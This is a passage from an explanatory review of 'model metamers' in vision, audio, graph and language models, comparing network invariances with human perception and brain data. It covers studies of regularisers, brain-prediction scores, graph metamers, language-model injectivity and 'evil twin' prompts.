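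Feather and colleagues point out, against their own conclusion, that people might have idiosyncratic invariances too. If someone could synthesise metamers from one person's brain, perhaps nobody else would recognise them. Such invariances would then be common among systems that recognise things, and a network that had them might be no more alien to us than another person is. Nobody can test this directly, because the synthesis needs a detailed record of the system's activations and of how they depend on the input, which isn't available for a brain.

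They reply that adversarial training and reduced aliasing removed a substantial part of the idiosyncratic invariances, so a recognition system can work without at least some of them. This is a fair answer to the claim that such invariances are unavoidable, but it doesn't show how many of these invariances people have.

Some newer methods study human perception more directly. Kamao and colleagues use people's perceptual judgements to guide the search for metamers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used networks to create ambiguous images of digits, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people to build a dataset of images that people read differently. If one person sees a 3 where another sees an 8, they draw the boundary between the digits in different places, but this doesn't show that either has metamers the other couldn't recognise.

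### What brain-prediction scores leave out

Neuroscientists often judge a network by how well its activations predict brain recordings. Brain-Score, a widely used set of such tests, relies mainly on regression. It fits a weighted sum of a network's activations to the responses of neurons in macaque visual cortex, then checks how well that sum predicts responses to new pictures.

For each of four visual areas, Feather and colleagues compared these scores with how well people recognised metamers from the same stage. The correlations were modest for V4 and for the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. None of the four correlations was significant after correction for multiple tests. Measurement noise probably doesn't explain the modest correlation for the inferior temporal cortex, because the estimated noise would have allowed a correlation as high as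 0.92.

The comparison for hearing used brain scans of eight people who had listened to 165 natural sounds. Over 17 networks, the correlation between brain prediction and metamer recognition was −0.06 across the whole auditory cortex and 0.58 in the region most selective for speech (corrected p = 0.08). The two may therefore be related in that region, but 17 networks are too few to settle it.

Brain scores miss what metamers reveal partly because the scores hardly differ between networks. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) compared networks with very different designs and found that their scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. The three networks with the highest V1 scores came from the VOneNet family, whose front end, like VOneAlexNet's, is modelled on V1. Such a front end evidently helps to predict V1, but it didn't make VOneAlexNet's metamers as recognisable as LowpassAlexNet's.

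The choice of pictures probably matters as well. Suppose a brain area keeps a, b and c separately, while a network stage keeps only a + b and c. In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels such as a and b usually have similar values, so half of a + b is a good estimate of a, and the network scores well. Only pictures with a sharp edge between a and b show that the network stage has lost the difference between them, and a test set may contain few such pictures.

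McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found that networks that predict brain responses about equally well can be sensitive to very different changes in an image. They fitted 14 standard networks to brain scans of four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs, using regions that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. Perturbations too small for people to notice could drastically change a network's predicted response, but a perturbation that strongly affected one network had little effect on the others. Fitting the networks to brain data had evidently not removed these differences between them.

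Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks transferred better. When McNeal and Ratan Murty made the perturbations large enough to have a strong effect, the ones aimed at the face region made pictures look either more or less like faces. This agrees with the metamer results. However, the adversarially trained networks were all versions of ResNet50, which may explain some of the transfer among them. McNeal and Ratan Murty also made no new recordings, so nobody has yet checked whether the face region responds to these pictures as predicted.

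A brain score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well one brain predicts another. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose to make this the standard. Alan Turing's original test concerned behaviour, and a machine passed if people couldn't distinguish it from a person. The *NeuroAI Turing test* adds a comparison of internal representations. The researcher chooses a measure of distance, M, and calculates two sets of values:

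Δ_organism = { M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals i and j }

Δ_model = { M(X_m, Xᵢ) for every animal i }

Here Xᵢ stands for the recordings from animal i and X_m for the model's activations in response to the same stimuli. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between its distances to the animals and the animals' distances to one another, and its distances aren't systematically larger. A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour.

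Some networks predict commonly used recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex about 90% as well as one animal's recordings predict another's. They fall well short of this standard for a frontal area of the primate brain, and for human hearing and language. Feather, Khosla and colleagues conclude that the field needs new datasets more than further small gains on the classic ones.

Because passing requires finding no significant difference, a small sample makes the test easier to pass. Three monkeys, for example, give only three pairs. In their 2025 proposal, Feather, Khosla and colleagues acknowledge that scarce or noisy data can make the test too lenient, but they treat this as a fault of the data, to be fixed with larger recordings and more varied stimuli. A network could also pass on recordings of responses to natural photographs and still have metamers that nobody recognises.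 That would count against it in the behavioural half of the test, and they cite the metamer experiments among the evidence that current networks fall short.

They apply the same reasoning to research on the inner workings of AI systems. They argue that a mechanism found in one individual should also appear in others, because otherwise it may be peculiar to that individual.

The outcome of such comparisons also depends on how flexibly the method can translate one system's activity into another's. Even two healthy brains will look different if the method has to pair up single neurons, but a method that can use almost any function may match activity from quite different brain areas. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) take the strictest set of functions that still translates activity between animals as accurately as possible,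 and use that set to compare a network with a brain.

They predict the brain from the network and the network from the brain. In the three-pixel example, the brain area predicts the network stage perfectly, because a and b determine a + b. Only predicting the brain from the network reveals that the stage has lost information. Predicting the network from the brain is needed to catch a network that represents things the brain doesn't.

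Thobani and colleagues tried this on copies of an AlexNet-based network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. A linear translation between two copies was only moderately accurate in the middle layers. The cause was the networks' *activation function*, a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative values with zero. The copies' activations were close to linearly related before this function was applied. When the researchers undid the function, translated the activations and then reapplied the function, the translation became considerably more accurate, and it was also easier to tell one layer from another.

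Some apparent differences between networks can therefore come from the method of comparison. The method can't explain why metamers fail to transfer, because in that test the second network labels the picture directly, without any translation. Thobani and colleagues also note that individual animals may have different metamers, so even the best translation between two brains may be imperfect. If people do have invariances that others don't share, then under a standard based on the differences between brains, a network's peculiarities would count against it only where they exceed the differences between people.

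## How the verdict depends on making and judging the metamers

By 2021, studies of network metamers seemed to contradict one another. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) had found the late stages of image networks unlike human vision. In the same year, Engstrom and colleagues reported that adversarially trained networks matched human vision well even at late stages. Researchers who synthesise pictures to explain what a network responds to had also obtained meaningful-looking images from the late stages of ordinary networks. Adversarial training changes a network, so the second result needn't conflict with the first, but the third does. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) attributed the disagreement mainly to how each group made its images.

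### Three choices of regulariser

A *regulariser* is an extra term in the loss that pushes a synthesised input towards some property, such as smoothness. Nanda and colleagues start from random noise and a target photograph, xₜ, and adjust the noisy image x by gradient descent to reduce

‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(xₜ)‖ + λR(x)

Here g(x) is the representation of x at the chosen stage, usually the last one before the labels. The first term is the same mismatch that Feather and colleagues minimise. R is the regulariser, and λ sets its weight.

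With R = 0, only the mismatch matters. A *human-leaning* regulariser favours images that look natural. One common version, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle more than smooth patches. Another requires the match to hold under small rotations, changes of size and shifts of colour. Nanda and colleagues report results for this one because it gave the best-looking images. They also devised an *adversarial* regulariser, which favours images that look as different as possible from the photograph while the network still encodes the two alike.

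People can't judge how different two images look at every step of gradient descent, so the adversarial regulariser uses LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a common estimate of perceptual distance. LPIPS runs both images through the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet, which researchers have tuned to fit human judgements of similarity, and measures how far apart the activations are. The regulariser is R(x) = −LPIPS(x, xₜ), with a minus sign because gradient descent lowers the loss and the aim is to raise the distance.

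The three-pixel stage that keeps only a + b and c shows how much the choice of regulariser can change the metamer, even though the stage's invariance stays the same. For the natural image (0.9, 0.3, 0.8), every image of the form (0.6 + t, 0.6 − t, 0.8) is an exact metamer, as long as all values stay between 0 and 1. Without a regulariser, descent from faint noise ended at (0.63, 0.57, 0.80). A light penalty on the squared differences between neighbours would lead to about (0.56, 0.64, 0.80), the smoothest of the metamers. An adversarial regulariser, with plain pixel distance in place of LPIPS, would lead to (0.2, 1.0, 0.8), which reverses the edge between the first two pixels.

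To compare full-sized networks, Nanda and colleagues made metamers of 100 photographs for each network and regulariser. They defined *alignment* as the share of metamers that are perceptually closer to the photograph than to the starting noise, and used LPIPS as the judge. For two versions of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the scores were:

| Regulariser | Standard training | Adversarial training |
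|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Human-leaning | 16% | 46% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 14% |

The adversarial regulariser brought almost every network's score close to zero. The only clear exceptions were this ResNet50 and an adversarially trained VGG16, which scored 11%. When the search began from much fainter noise, all six ImageNet networks scored between 2.5% and 4.5%.

The human-leaning regulariser made the standard network look better, which partly explains the conflict. But 16% is not a close match to human vision. Nanda and colleagues point out that many of the earlier studies relied on researchers inspecting the pictures themselves, with no numerical measure, which may explain some of the remaining conflict.

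Feather and colleagues tested a regulariser that biases metamers towards images people can recognise. They penalised total variation and extreme pixel values when making metamers of a standard AlexNet, then showed the results to 20 people. People recognised the regularised metamers better than the plain ones, but less well than metamers of an adversarially trained AlexNet, and far less well than photographs. The regulariser also tended to worsen the match between the network's responses to the metamer and to the original image. At one early stage, under the heaviest smoothing, only 2 of 400 images met the study's criteria for a metamer.

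This is a good reason to distrust heavily regularised pictures as evidence of shared invariances. If the regulariser outweighs the mismatch, the result may no longer be a metamer. Even when the match holds, the smooth outline of the bear that a person recognises may come from the regulariser. Feather and colleagues add that it isn't obvious what regulariser would suit sound.

### Closer to the photograph than to noise

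Nanda and colleagues also surveyed online workers, three per survey, using only metamers made without a regulariser. In the two-choice version, a worker saw a metamer and picked which it resembled more, the target photograph or the noise the search had started from. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, workers picked the photograph 5.3% of the time when the network had standard training and 99.5% of the time when it had adversarial training.

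The first figure is far below the 50% that guessing would give, because workers saw the standard network's metamers as noise and consistently chose the noise.

The two-choice survey is much easier than the recognition test used by Feather and colleagues, whose participants often couldn't name late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks. This may explain why the second figure seems to clash with their results. A brown smudge on a green ground looks more like a photograph of a bear in a meadow than like coloured static, even if nobody could tell that the smudge is a bear. The survey worker can also see the photograph, whereas people in the recognition test see only the metamer.

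A further experiment by Nanda and colleagues shows that people can do well in the survey without recognising anything. They made metamers of random noise targets, which contained no object to name. Workers still matched the adversarially trained ResNet50's metamers to the target 71% of the time for one kind of noise and 94% for another.

In another survey, workers matched each metamer to one of three photographs, where guessing would give 33%. They were right 99.5% of the time for the adversarially trained ResNet50 and 38% for the standard one. When the three photographs were chosen to look alike, workers were still right 97% of the time for the adversarially trained network, so easy alternatives don't fully explain the 99.5%. The network's metamers must therefore keep much of what distinguishes a picture from similar ones, even where this isn't enough for someone to name the object unaided.

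The surveys also showed that LPIPS often scored adversarially trained networks much too low, though it ranked the networks roughly as people did, which is mainly what Nanda and colleagues needed from it. People matched the ResNet50's metamers to the photograph 99.5% of the time, but LPIPS did so only 54% of the time. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as a ranking, and they probably understate how similar the images look to people.

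Results from four adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, independently support the finding that a network's robustness does not always predict how human-like its invariances are. All four labelled between 48% and 53% of adversarial examples correctly, but people judged 99% of DenseNet121's metamers to be closer to the target than to the noise, compared with only 39% of VGG16's.

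### Average and worst-case metamers

Nanda and colleagues recommend using no regulariser when comparing networks. The adversarial regulariser makes nearly every network look equally bad, so it can't be used to tell which kinds of training help. The human-leaning regulariser favours certain images regardless of what information the network has kept, and can hide differences between networks. For example, two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet18 and InceptionV3, scored 63% and 23% without a regulariser when measured with LPIPS, but 79% and 65% with the human-leaning one.

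When people judged the unregularised metamers of the same two networks, the scores were 96% and 82%, only 14 points apart. Much of the 40-point gap apparently came from LPIPS, so a smaller gap under the human-leaning regulariser doesn't show that the regulariser concealed a real difference.

A better argument is that the starting noise contains no bear, so if the search uses only the network's activations and a bear appears, the information must have come from the network. A regulariser that favours human perception can't supply a bear, but it can clean up faint traces of one that people would otherwise have missed.

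Even without the regulariser, the starting image and the path of gradient descent determine which metamer the search produces. Nanda and colleagues found that changing the starting noise made little difference, but starting from a photograph can change the result. Feather and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers make small changes to a photograph from one category until its activations match those of a photograph from another. To people, it still looks like the first photograph. A search that starts from a photograph of a bird can therefore end with an image that people call a bird but that the network encodes much as it encodes a bear.

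Metamers made from noise without a regulariser are therefore typical of what one search method finds. They aren't a random sample of all the inputs the network treats as the same, so the name "average case" slightly overstates how representative they are. They do allow fair comparisons if every network gets the same search, though, as noted earlier, gradient descent may work differently in different networks.

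The worst case tests whether any image exists that the network encodes like the photograph but people see as something else entirely, and one confirmed example is enough to show that it does. This matters wherever someone might search for such images on purpose, but it is little evidence of how often they would turn up otherwise. The two measures can also give different results when comparing networks. LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet resisted the bird-to-bear kind of attack about equally well, although people recognise one network's ordinary metamers more easily than the other's.

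Nanda and colleagues call their worst-case metamers *controversial stimuli*, a term from a 2020 paper by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte on comparing neural networks as models of human cognition. Researchers test models on inputs that the models disagree about, because they can't tell which model is wrong when the models agree. Kamao and colleagues describe a related method, maximum differentiation competition, which creates pairs of images on which rival models of perception disagree as much as possible.

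When LPIPS stands in for a person, the adversarial regulariser finds disagreements between two networks, in images that the network under test encodes alike and the network inside LPIPS encodes differently. Only people can settle which network is closer to human vision, and Nanda and colleagues didn't include these images in their surveys. Some examples they print look nothing like the target, so the worst case is evidently bad for at least some photographs. The near-zero scores are less certain, because LPIPS had already scored the adversarially trained networks too low, and here gradient descent could also exploit its errors, much as it exploits a classifier's errors to make adversarial examples.

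People have judged images from a different search for extreme invariances. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) look for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one stage of a network, while a chosen later unit, such as the output for "cup", stays about as active as it is for the reference. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, uses an evolutionary algorithm and doesn't need gradients. The algorithm adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers, an image generator turns each code into a picture, and the algorithm keeps the codes that best meet both goals.

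The distance can be measured in pixels or at a deeper stage, and the choice affects which properties of the image change. Increasing the distance in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Increasing it at a middle stage altered texture and colour, and increasing it at a late stage altered the viewpoint or the number of objects.

Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. At every depth, they recognised images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 more easily than those from a standard one. But the benefit of adversarial training shrank as the stretching moved to deeper stages, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the standard network's became easier. Tausani and colleagues didn't find these trends with metamers, which they say cover a much narrower range of images around the original.

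The method has a looser standard of equivalence, though, because its images only have to preserve one unit's activity, whereas a metamer has to match every activation at a stage. Even that one unit's activity fell by 34% on average in a test on the adversarially trained network with pixel stretching. The generator had also learned from natural pictures, so it acts as a strong human-leaning regulariser and makes noise-like images unlikely. The search is therefore a poor guide to the true worst case, even though it is designed to push images as far as possible.

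The fall in recognition with depth may also depend on the type of adversarial training. The networks whose images were shown to people had been trained with a limit on the total length of each perturbation. When a ResNet50 was trained with a limit on the change to each pixel instead, other networks recognised its images at least as well when the stretching was done at deeper layers. Tausani and colleagues didn't test those images on people.

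### Metamers matched to several networks

Matching several networks at once works much like adding a regulariser, because fewer images match all the networks than match any one of them. Lukas and colleagues obtained recognisable late-stage metamers from four convolutional networks (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt-B). The optimisation switched between the networks every ten steps, for 40,000 steps in all.

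About 25 networks that had not been used to make the images then tried to label them. On average they gave late-stage metamers the original's label 42% of the time, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. They scored only 48% on early-stage metamers and 55% on middle-stage ones, although people could easily recognise the early-stage metamers. Lukas and colleagues note that slight changes in an image's statistics can mislead a classifier even when people still recognise the image.

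This complicates using networks as stand-ins for people, because here the networks seem to have failed on images that people would find easy. The 42% could therefore underestimate what people would recognise at late stages.

A recognisable joint metamer is also evidence about the four networks as a group, not about any one of them. It suggests that together they discard less of the information people need than each does alone, which helps show which invariances the task itself encourages. But AlexNet on its own still merges inputs that people separate, so the result doesn't show that a single network someone plans to use is free of this problem.

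### Searching for human metamers directly

All these methods start with a network's metamers and test how people perceive them. Kamao and colleagues' framework, MAME (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration), starts with human perception instead. It changes a photograph step by step and uses a person's answers to find where the change becomes visible. A network supplies only the directions of change.

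To choose the directions, they ran 1,000 photographs through an adversarially trained ResNet50 and read its activations at an early, a middle and a late stage. They summarised each stage with a *Gram matrix*, a table of how strongly each pair of features occurs together anywhere in the image. For features i and j, with activations F at each position k, the entry is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ

Summing over positions discards where things are, so the table describes something like the image's texture. Kamao and colleagues then used independent component analysis to separate the ways these tables vary from photograph to photograph, and kept the three components that explained the most variation at each stage.

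Eight people took part, each for 1,350 trials over two days. In each trial they looked at a fixed point while the original and an altered version appeared off to one side, one after the other, for 200 milliseconds each. One of the two then appeared again, and the participant reported which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next alteration smaller, and one mistake made it larger. This procedure settles around the size of change that people detect 70.7% of the time. The 54 conditions combined three stages, three components, two directions along each component and three distances from the centre of gaze.

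People were least sensitive to changes along the early-stage directions. The units of change aren't fully comparable between stages, so Kamao and colleagues also measured how much each just-noticeable change altered the image, using contrast and three similarity measures, including LPIPS. By all four measures, early-stage changes could alter the image most before people noticed.

These directions are chosen so that any step along them changes the network's representation. If people don't notice a large step, the network is more sensitive to that change than they are. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's low-level features match human vision less well than its high-level features do.

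This finding and the usual metamer result can both be true of the same network, even though they look like opposites. In the usual result, people recognise metamers from early stages and fail on those from late stages. The two tests detect opposite faults. An unrecognisable metamer shows that a network ignores something people need, while a large threshold in MAME shows that a network responds to something people don't see. An early stage that keeps nearly every detail of an image will therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second.

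Some of the mismatch may also have arisen because the images were shown in peripheral vision, which the network doesn't have. They appeared between 4 and 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, where people see fine detail poorly. Kamao and colleagues suggest that the network's first filters, which cover only 7 by 7 pixels, don't capture the coarser components of an image. The early-stage thresholds rose from about 51 units at 4 degrees to 71 at 12, while the late-stage thresholds hardly changed.

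Three components per stage are also a small sample of the possible directions, and directions drawn from many photographs may suit early vision poorly if its sensitivity depends on the particular image. Another method is to calculate the changes to a single image to which a model is most and least sensitive, known as *eigen-distortions*. Kamao and colleagues describe a 2017 study that used this method and found that models imitating the first steps of human vision predicted people's sensitivity better than standard convolutional networks did. This finding supports Kamao and colleagues' conclusion about low-level features using a different method.

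### Generated scenes that people take for the original

In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) ask what people retain after looking around a scene. Their system, MetamerGen, is built on Stable Diffusion, a model that turns noise into a realistic picture guided by a description. Here the description combines a vision transformer's detailed features of the places where a viewer looked with its features of a blurred copy of the whole scene, and the system fills in the rest.

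Forty-five people each completed 300 trials. In each trial, they looked freely at a photograph until their eyes had rested on one to ten places. The photograph then disappeared for five seconds while MetamerGen generated a version based on those places. A second image, either this version or the original, appeared for 200 milliseconds, and they judged whether it was the same as the first. Raina and colleagues left out photographs with people, clocks or printed text, which the image generator handles badly.

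Participants called the generated scenes "same" 29.4% of the time. Another 12 people, who saw versions based on randomly chosen places, did so 27.7% of the time, and the difference wasn't significant. Where someone looked therefore had little effect on how often people called a generated scene "same".

DreamSim, a network-based measure trained on human judgements of similarity, best predicted whether a scene passed. The scene's apparent depth and layout also helped, but similarity in pixel values didn't. Eight measures together explained about 4% of the variation in people's answers, too little to show what makes a scene pass.

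These scenes are metamers in a much looser sense than two lights that no one can tell apart. After five seconds and a brief second look, a person may answer "same" because they have forgotten a detail or had no time to check it. That suits a study of what people understand and remember, but the same two images might be easy to tell apart side by side. The generator was also trained on real photographs, which keeps its output plausible, so the results are better evidence of which differences people tolerate than of the invariances of the network that supplied the features.

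A follow-up with ten new viewers showed how much the rate depends on the other images in the experiment. Some scenes were now generated from only the blurred copy, and people called 45.8% of those "same". Others were generated from only the places where the viewer had looked. These often got the rest of the scene badly wrong, and people called only 8.4% of them "same". The full system hadn't changed, but people called 54.5% of its scenes "same", nearly twice the rate in the main experiment. Raina and colleagues think the obviously wrong scenes made people more willing to accept the good ones.

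## Metamers in graph networks and language models

Pictures and sounds suit the metamer test because their values can change by tiny amounts, which lets gradient descent work on them, and because people can easily judge the results. Anyone can say whether a picture shows a bear, for example. The inputs to graph neural networks (sets of connected items) and language models (text) lack one or both of these advantages, so researchers need other ways to synthesise metamers for these models and to judge the results.

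### Graph metamers

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and each paper's features record which words it contains. At each layer, a graph neural network combines a node's activations with a weighted sum of its neighbours' activations. The network can then label each node, for example with the paper's subject.

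*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a *graph metamer* as a graph that gives nearly the same activations as a reference graph at a chosen layer. As with images, the search starts from random values and uses gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. A *feature metamer* keeps the edges and changes the features, while a *structural metamer* has different edges.

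Most of Xu and colleagues' datasets have features that are either 0 or 1, which gradient descent can't adjust gradually. They therefore use it to adjust a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. Before each pass through the network, they set the highest-scoring features to 1 and the rest to 0, but they calculate the gradient as if the network had received the scores.

Feature metamers are hard to avoid. If a node has d features and the layer responds to r independent directions of change, the other d − r directions leave its output the same. The three-pixel stage that keeps only a + b and c has d = 3 and r = 2, so its output stays the same in one direction, when a rises and b falls by the same amount. A layer with 16 outputs responds to at most 16 directions, so with 500 features per node, at least 484 directions leave its output the same.

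Few people could look at a long list of 0s and 1s and name its subject, so Xu and colleagues replaced the human judge with a formula. S is the cosine similarity between the original features and the metamer's, and M is the share of nodes that keep their label. The *consistency score* is

C = S × M + (1 − S) × (1 − M)

The score is high if similar features get the same labels or dissimilar features get different ones. Xu and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that the network is too invariant.

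The study tested six architectures on five datasets, matching activations at the first layer, and scored how similar the metamers' features were to the originals. GCN, ChebNet, GraphSAGE and GIN scored between 11% and 24%. On the Cora citation dataset, GCN's metamers scored only 11%, but 96% of the papers kept their label. GAT and Graphormer, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, did best on every dataset, with scores from 17% to 48%. In four-layer networks, the score fell as the matched layer got deeper, much as people's recognition of image metamers does.

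The formula is a poor substitute for human judgment, though. Two real papers on the same subject may share few words and should still get the same label, but the formula lowers the network's score when they do. It also raises the score when a match fails. On the Squirrel dataset, GCN's metamers were only 5% similar to the originals, yet its score was 19%, higher than on Cora. Most of that score came from the 16% of nodes whose label had changed, a change that would have disqualified an image metamer.

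Xu and colleagues also searched for structural metamers of GCN and ChebNet. The graphs they found had almost the same structure as the originals, as measured by the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, but only about 80% of the nodes kept their label. They conclude that these networks probably have no structural metamers.

One unsuccessful search is weak evidence for that, and there are simple counterexamples. Six identical nodes can form one ring or two separate triangles. In both graphs, every node has two identical neighbours, so a network that only combines neighbours' features gives the same activations for both. A person sees the difference at once. The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel also compares nodes through their neighbours, so it can't distinguish these graphs either.

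Four changes made the networks less invariant, as measured by the consistency score: adversarial training, shortcut connections, wider layers, and a smoother activation function in place of the one that sets negative values to zero. Adversarial training improved the score most steadily. But as in the recognition test, a layer that copied its input would get a perfect score, so a higher score doesn't show that the network ignores the same things as people.

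### Why exact text metamers are absent

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. It converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. Gradient descent can change a pixel in small steps, such as from 0.50 to 0.51, but it can't change a token this way because no token lies one per cent of the way from "bear" to "dog". If gradient descent adjusts the embeddings instead, the result usually doesn't match any token. As Melamed, McCabe and colleagues explain in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), researchers have to search over whole tokens, which is slower and less reliable.

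Even a perfect search would find no exact metamers in most language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token. In symbols,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where s and s′ are prompts, θ stands for the model's weights, and r is the final layer's activations at the last token, the *state* from which the model predicts what comes next. The theorem covers *decoder-only transformers*, the usual design for language models, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. It has four main conditions:

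- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The model's operations are smooth in a strict mathematical sense (*real-analytic*), which excludes the rule that sets negative values to zero.
- The initial weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

A network can compress its input and still give different inputs different outputs. Suppose a stage receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs 0.62a + 0.41b. If a and b can take any value, infinitely many pairs give the same output. If each can only be 0 or 1, the four possible inputs give 0, 0.41, 0.62 and 1.03, which are all different. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would give the same output if the two weights were equal, but weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of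 being exactly equal.

The proof extends this reasoning to whole models. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so all the thin sets together are still thin, and random initial weights have zero probability of landing on them. Training changes the distribution of possible weights but keeps that probability at zero.

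Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in ordinary models. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models. They then added every possible next token to the ten prompts with the closest states, which gave over 343 billion pairs in each of two models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its states at every position, not just the last, and it reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly in GPT-2 Small.

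The theorem depends on there being only finitely many possible text prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models do merge inputs if those inputs can be arbitrary numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't suggest that language models are inherently better than image networks at keeping information.

### Near-metamers

Image metamers match the original image's activations closely but not exactly. By a similar standard, two texts could count as metamers even if they produce slightly different states in the model.

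Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that two different texts can have states that are arbitrarily close together. They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. The two states converge as the sequence gets longer, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance.

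Suppose later computations receive only the average of the digits in a prompt. A 0 followed by 49 ones has an average of 0.98, and a 0 followed by 50 ones has an average of about 0.9804. Many language models store activations in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.0039 apart. Both averages round to 0.98046875, so every later computation gives the same result for both prompts.

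Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, a 2024 model, the difference between two such states approached the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states distinct. People can't tell 49 ones from 50 at a glance either, so these near-metamers are weak evidence that the model fails to represent a difference people notice.

Ordinary numbers may be a better place to look for metamers. *TIDE* (2026) compared sentences that differed in one token and found that their states in a small Llama model stayed close until the last few layers. When the differing tokens were numbers, the states were close even in the last layer, though a reader would care whether a ticket costs 40 or 90 pounds. However, the comparison measured only distance, and a small difference between states can still change a model's answer.

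Coarser rounding can produce exact collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) drew prompts from 100,000 texts and rounded the states of several Llama and Qwen models. No two prompts shared a state at 8 bits per value, but at 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in one Llama model, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but activations can still take many different values when the weights are rounded.

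A model also might not use the difference between two states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to outputs, so two prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities, but these may differ only in a distant decimal place. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) notes that earlier work left open how the information recoverable from a state relates to what the model uses for its predictions.

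### Garbled text that models treat like the original

Other researchers match only what a model does with a text, ignoring its internal states. Melamed and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions, sampled 100 responses to each from a model called Vicuna, and searched for other prompts that made the same responses likely. They measured the difference between an original prompt p* and a new prompt p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of

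log P(response | p*) − log P(response | p)

over responses to p*. It is zero if the two prompts lead to the same distribution of responses.

The search often found strings that people would call gibberish, which Melamed and colleagues named *evil twins*. For the instruction "Describe the star formation process", the garbled twin had a divergence of 4.4, compared with 16.3 for a readable guess by GPT-4, which had seen the sampled responses. When the search started from GPT-4's guesses, it improved on them in 92% of comparisons. The garbled prompts often worked on other models too. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to between 36 and 75 of the 100 prompts, depending on the model tested.

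A low divergence doesn't always mean that both prompts have the same meaning to the model. The measure depends on the exact wording of the responses, so a good paraphrase can score badly if it leads to a slightly different style of answer. The twins also aren't wholly meaningless to people, since the one for "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains the words "aerate soil".

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 machine-made ten-token prompts that made the language model Pythia produce exactly the same continuation as a natural text did. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the continuation. Some of the rest were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely related to the continuation. The last token had the most influence and usually led naturally into the continuation.

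The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. Half of the marked tokens had at most two replacements that left the continuation unchanged, while the median for the other tokens was 15. So the researchers could make some sense of the prompts, though they had seen the continuations first. They also cite earlier work in which machine-made prompts and natural text often took different paths through a model's layers. A machine-made prompt may produce the same output as the original without being its metamer at any earlier layer.

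Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract facts from garbled text. They searched for noisy versions of short passages that two models could translate back, then asked other models ordinary questions about them. As a control, they shuffled the words of the original passages and inserted special characters. The average accuracies of five models that had played no part in the search were:

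| Passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled | 54% | 27% |

The search therefore preserved information that shuffling loses. But the garbled passages kept many of the original words, and results were much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words from the search. The representations of the garbled and natural passages became much more alike only after the model had processed the question. The question evidently helps the model interpret the passage, and it might help a person too.

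Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, applied the idea behind controversial images to sentences. They asked 100 native English speakers which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to encounter. Nine language models predicted people's choices about equally well for random pairs of natural sentences, but their accuracy differed widely for pairs on which two models disagreed. GPT-2 predicted people's choices best overall.

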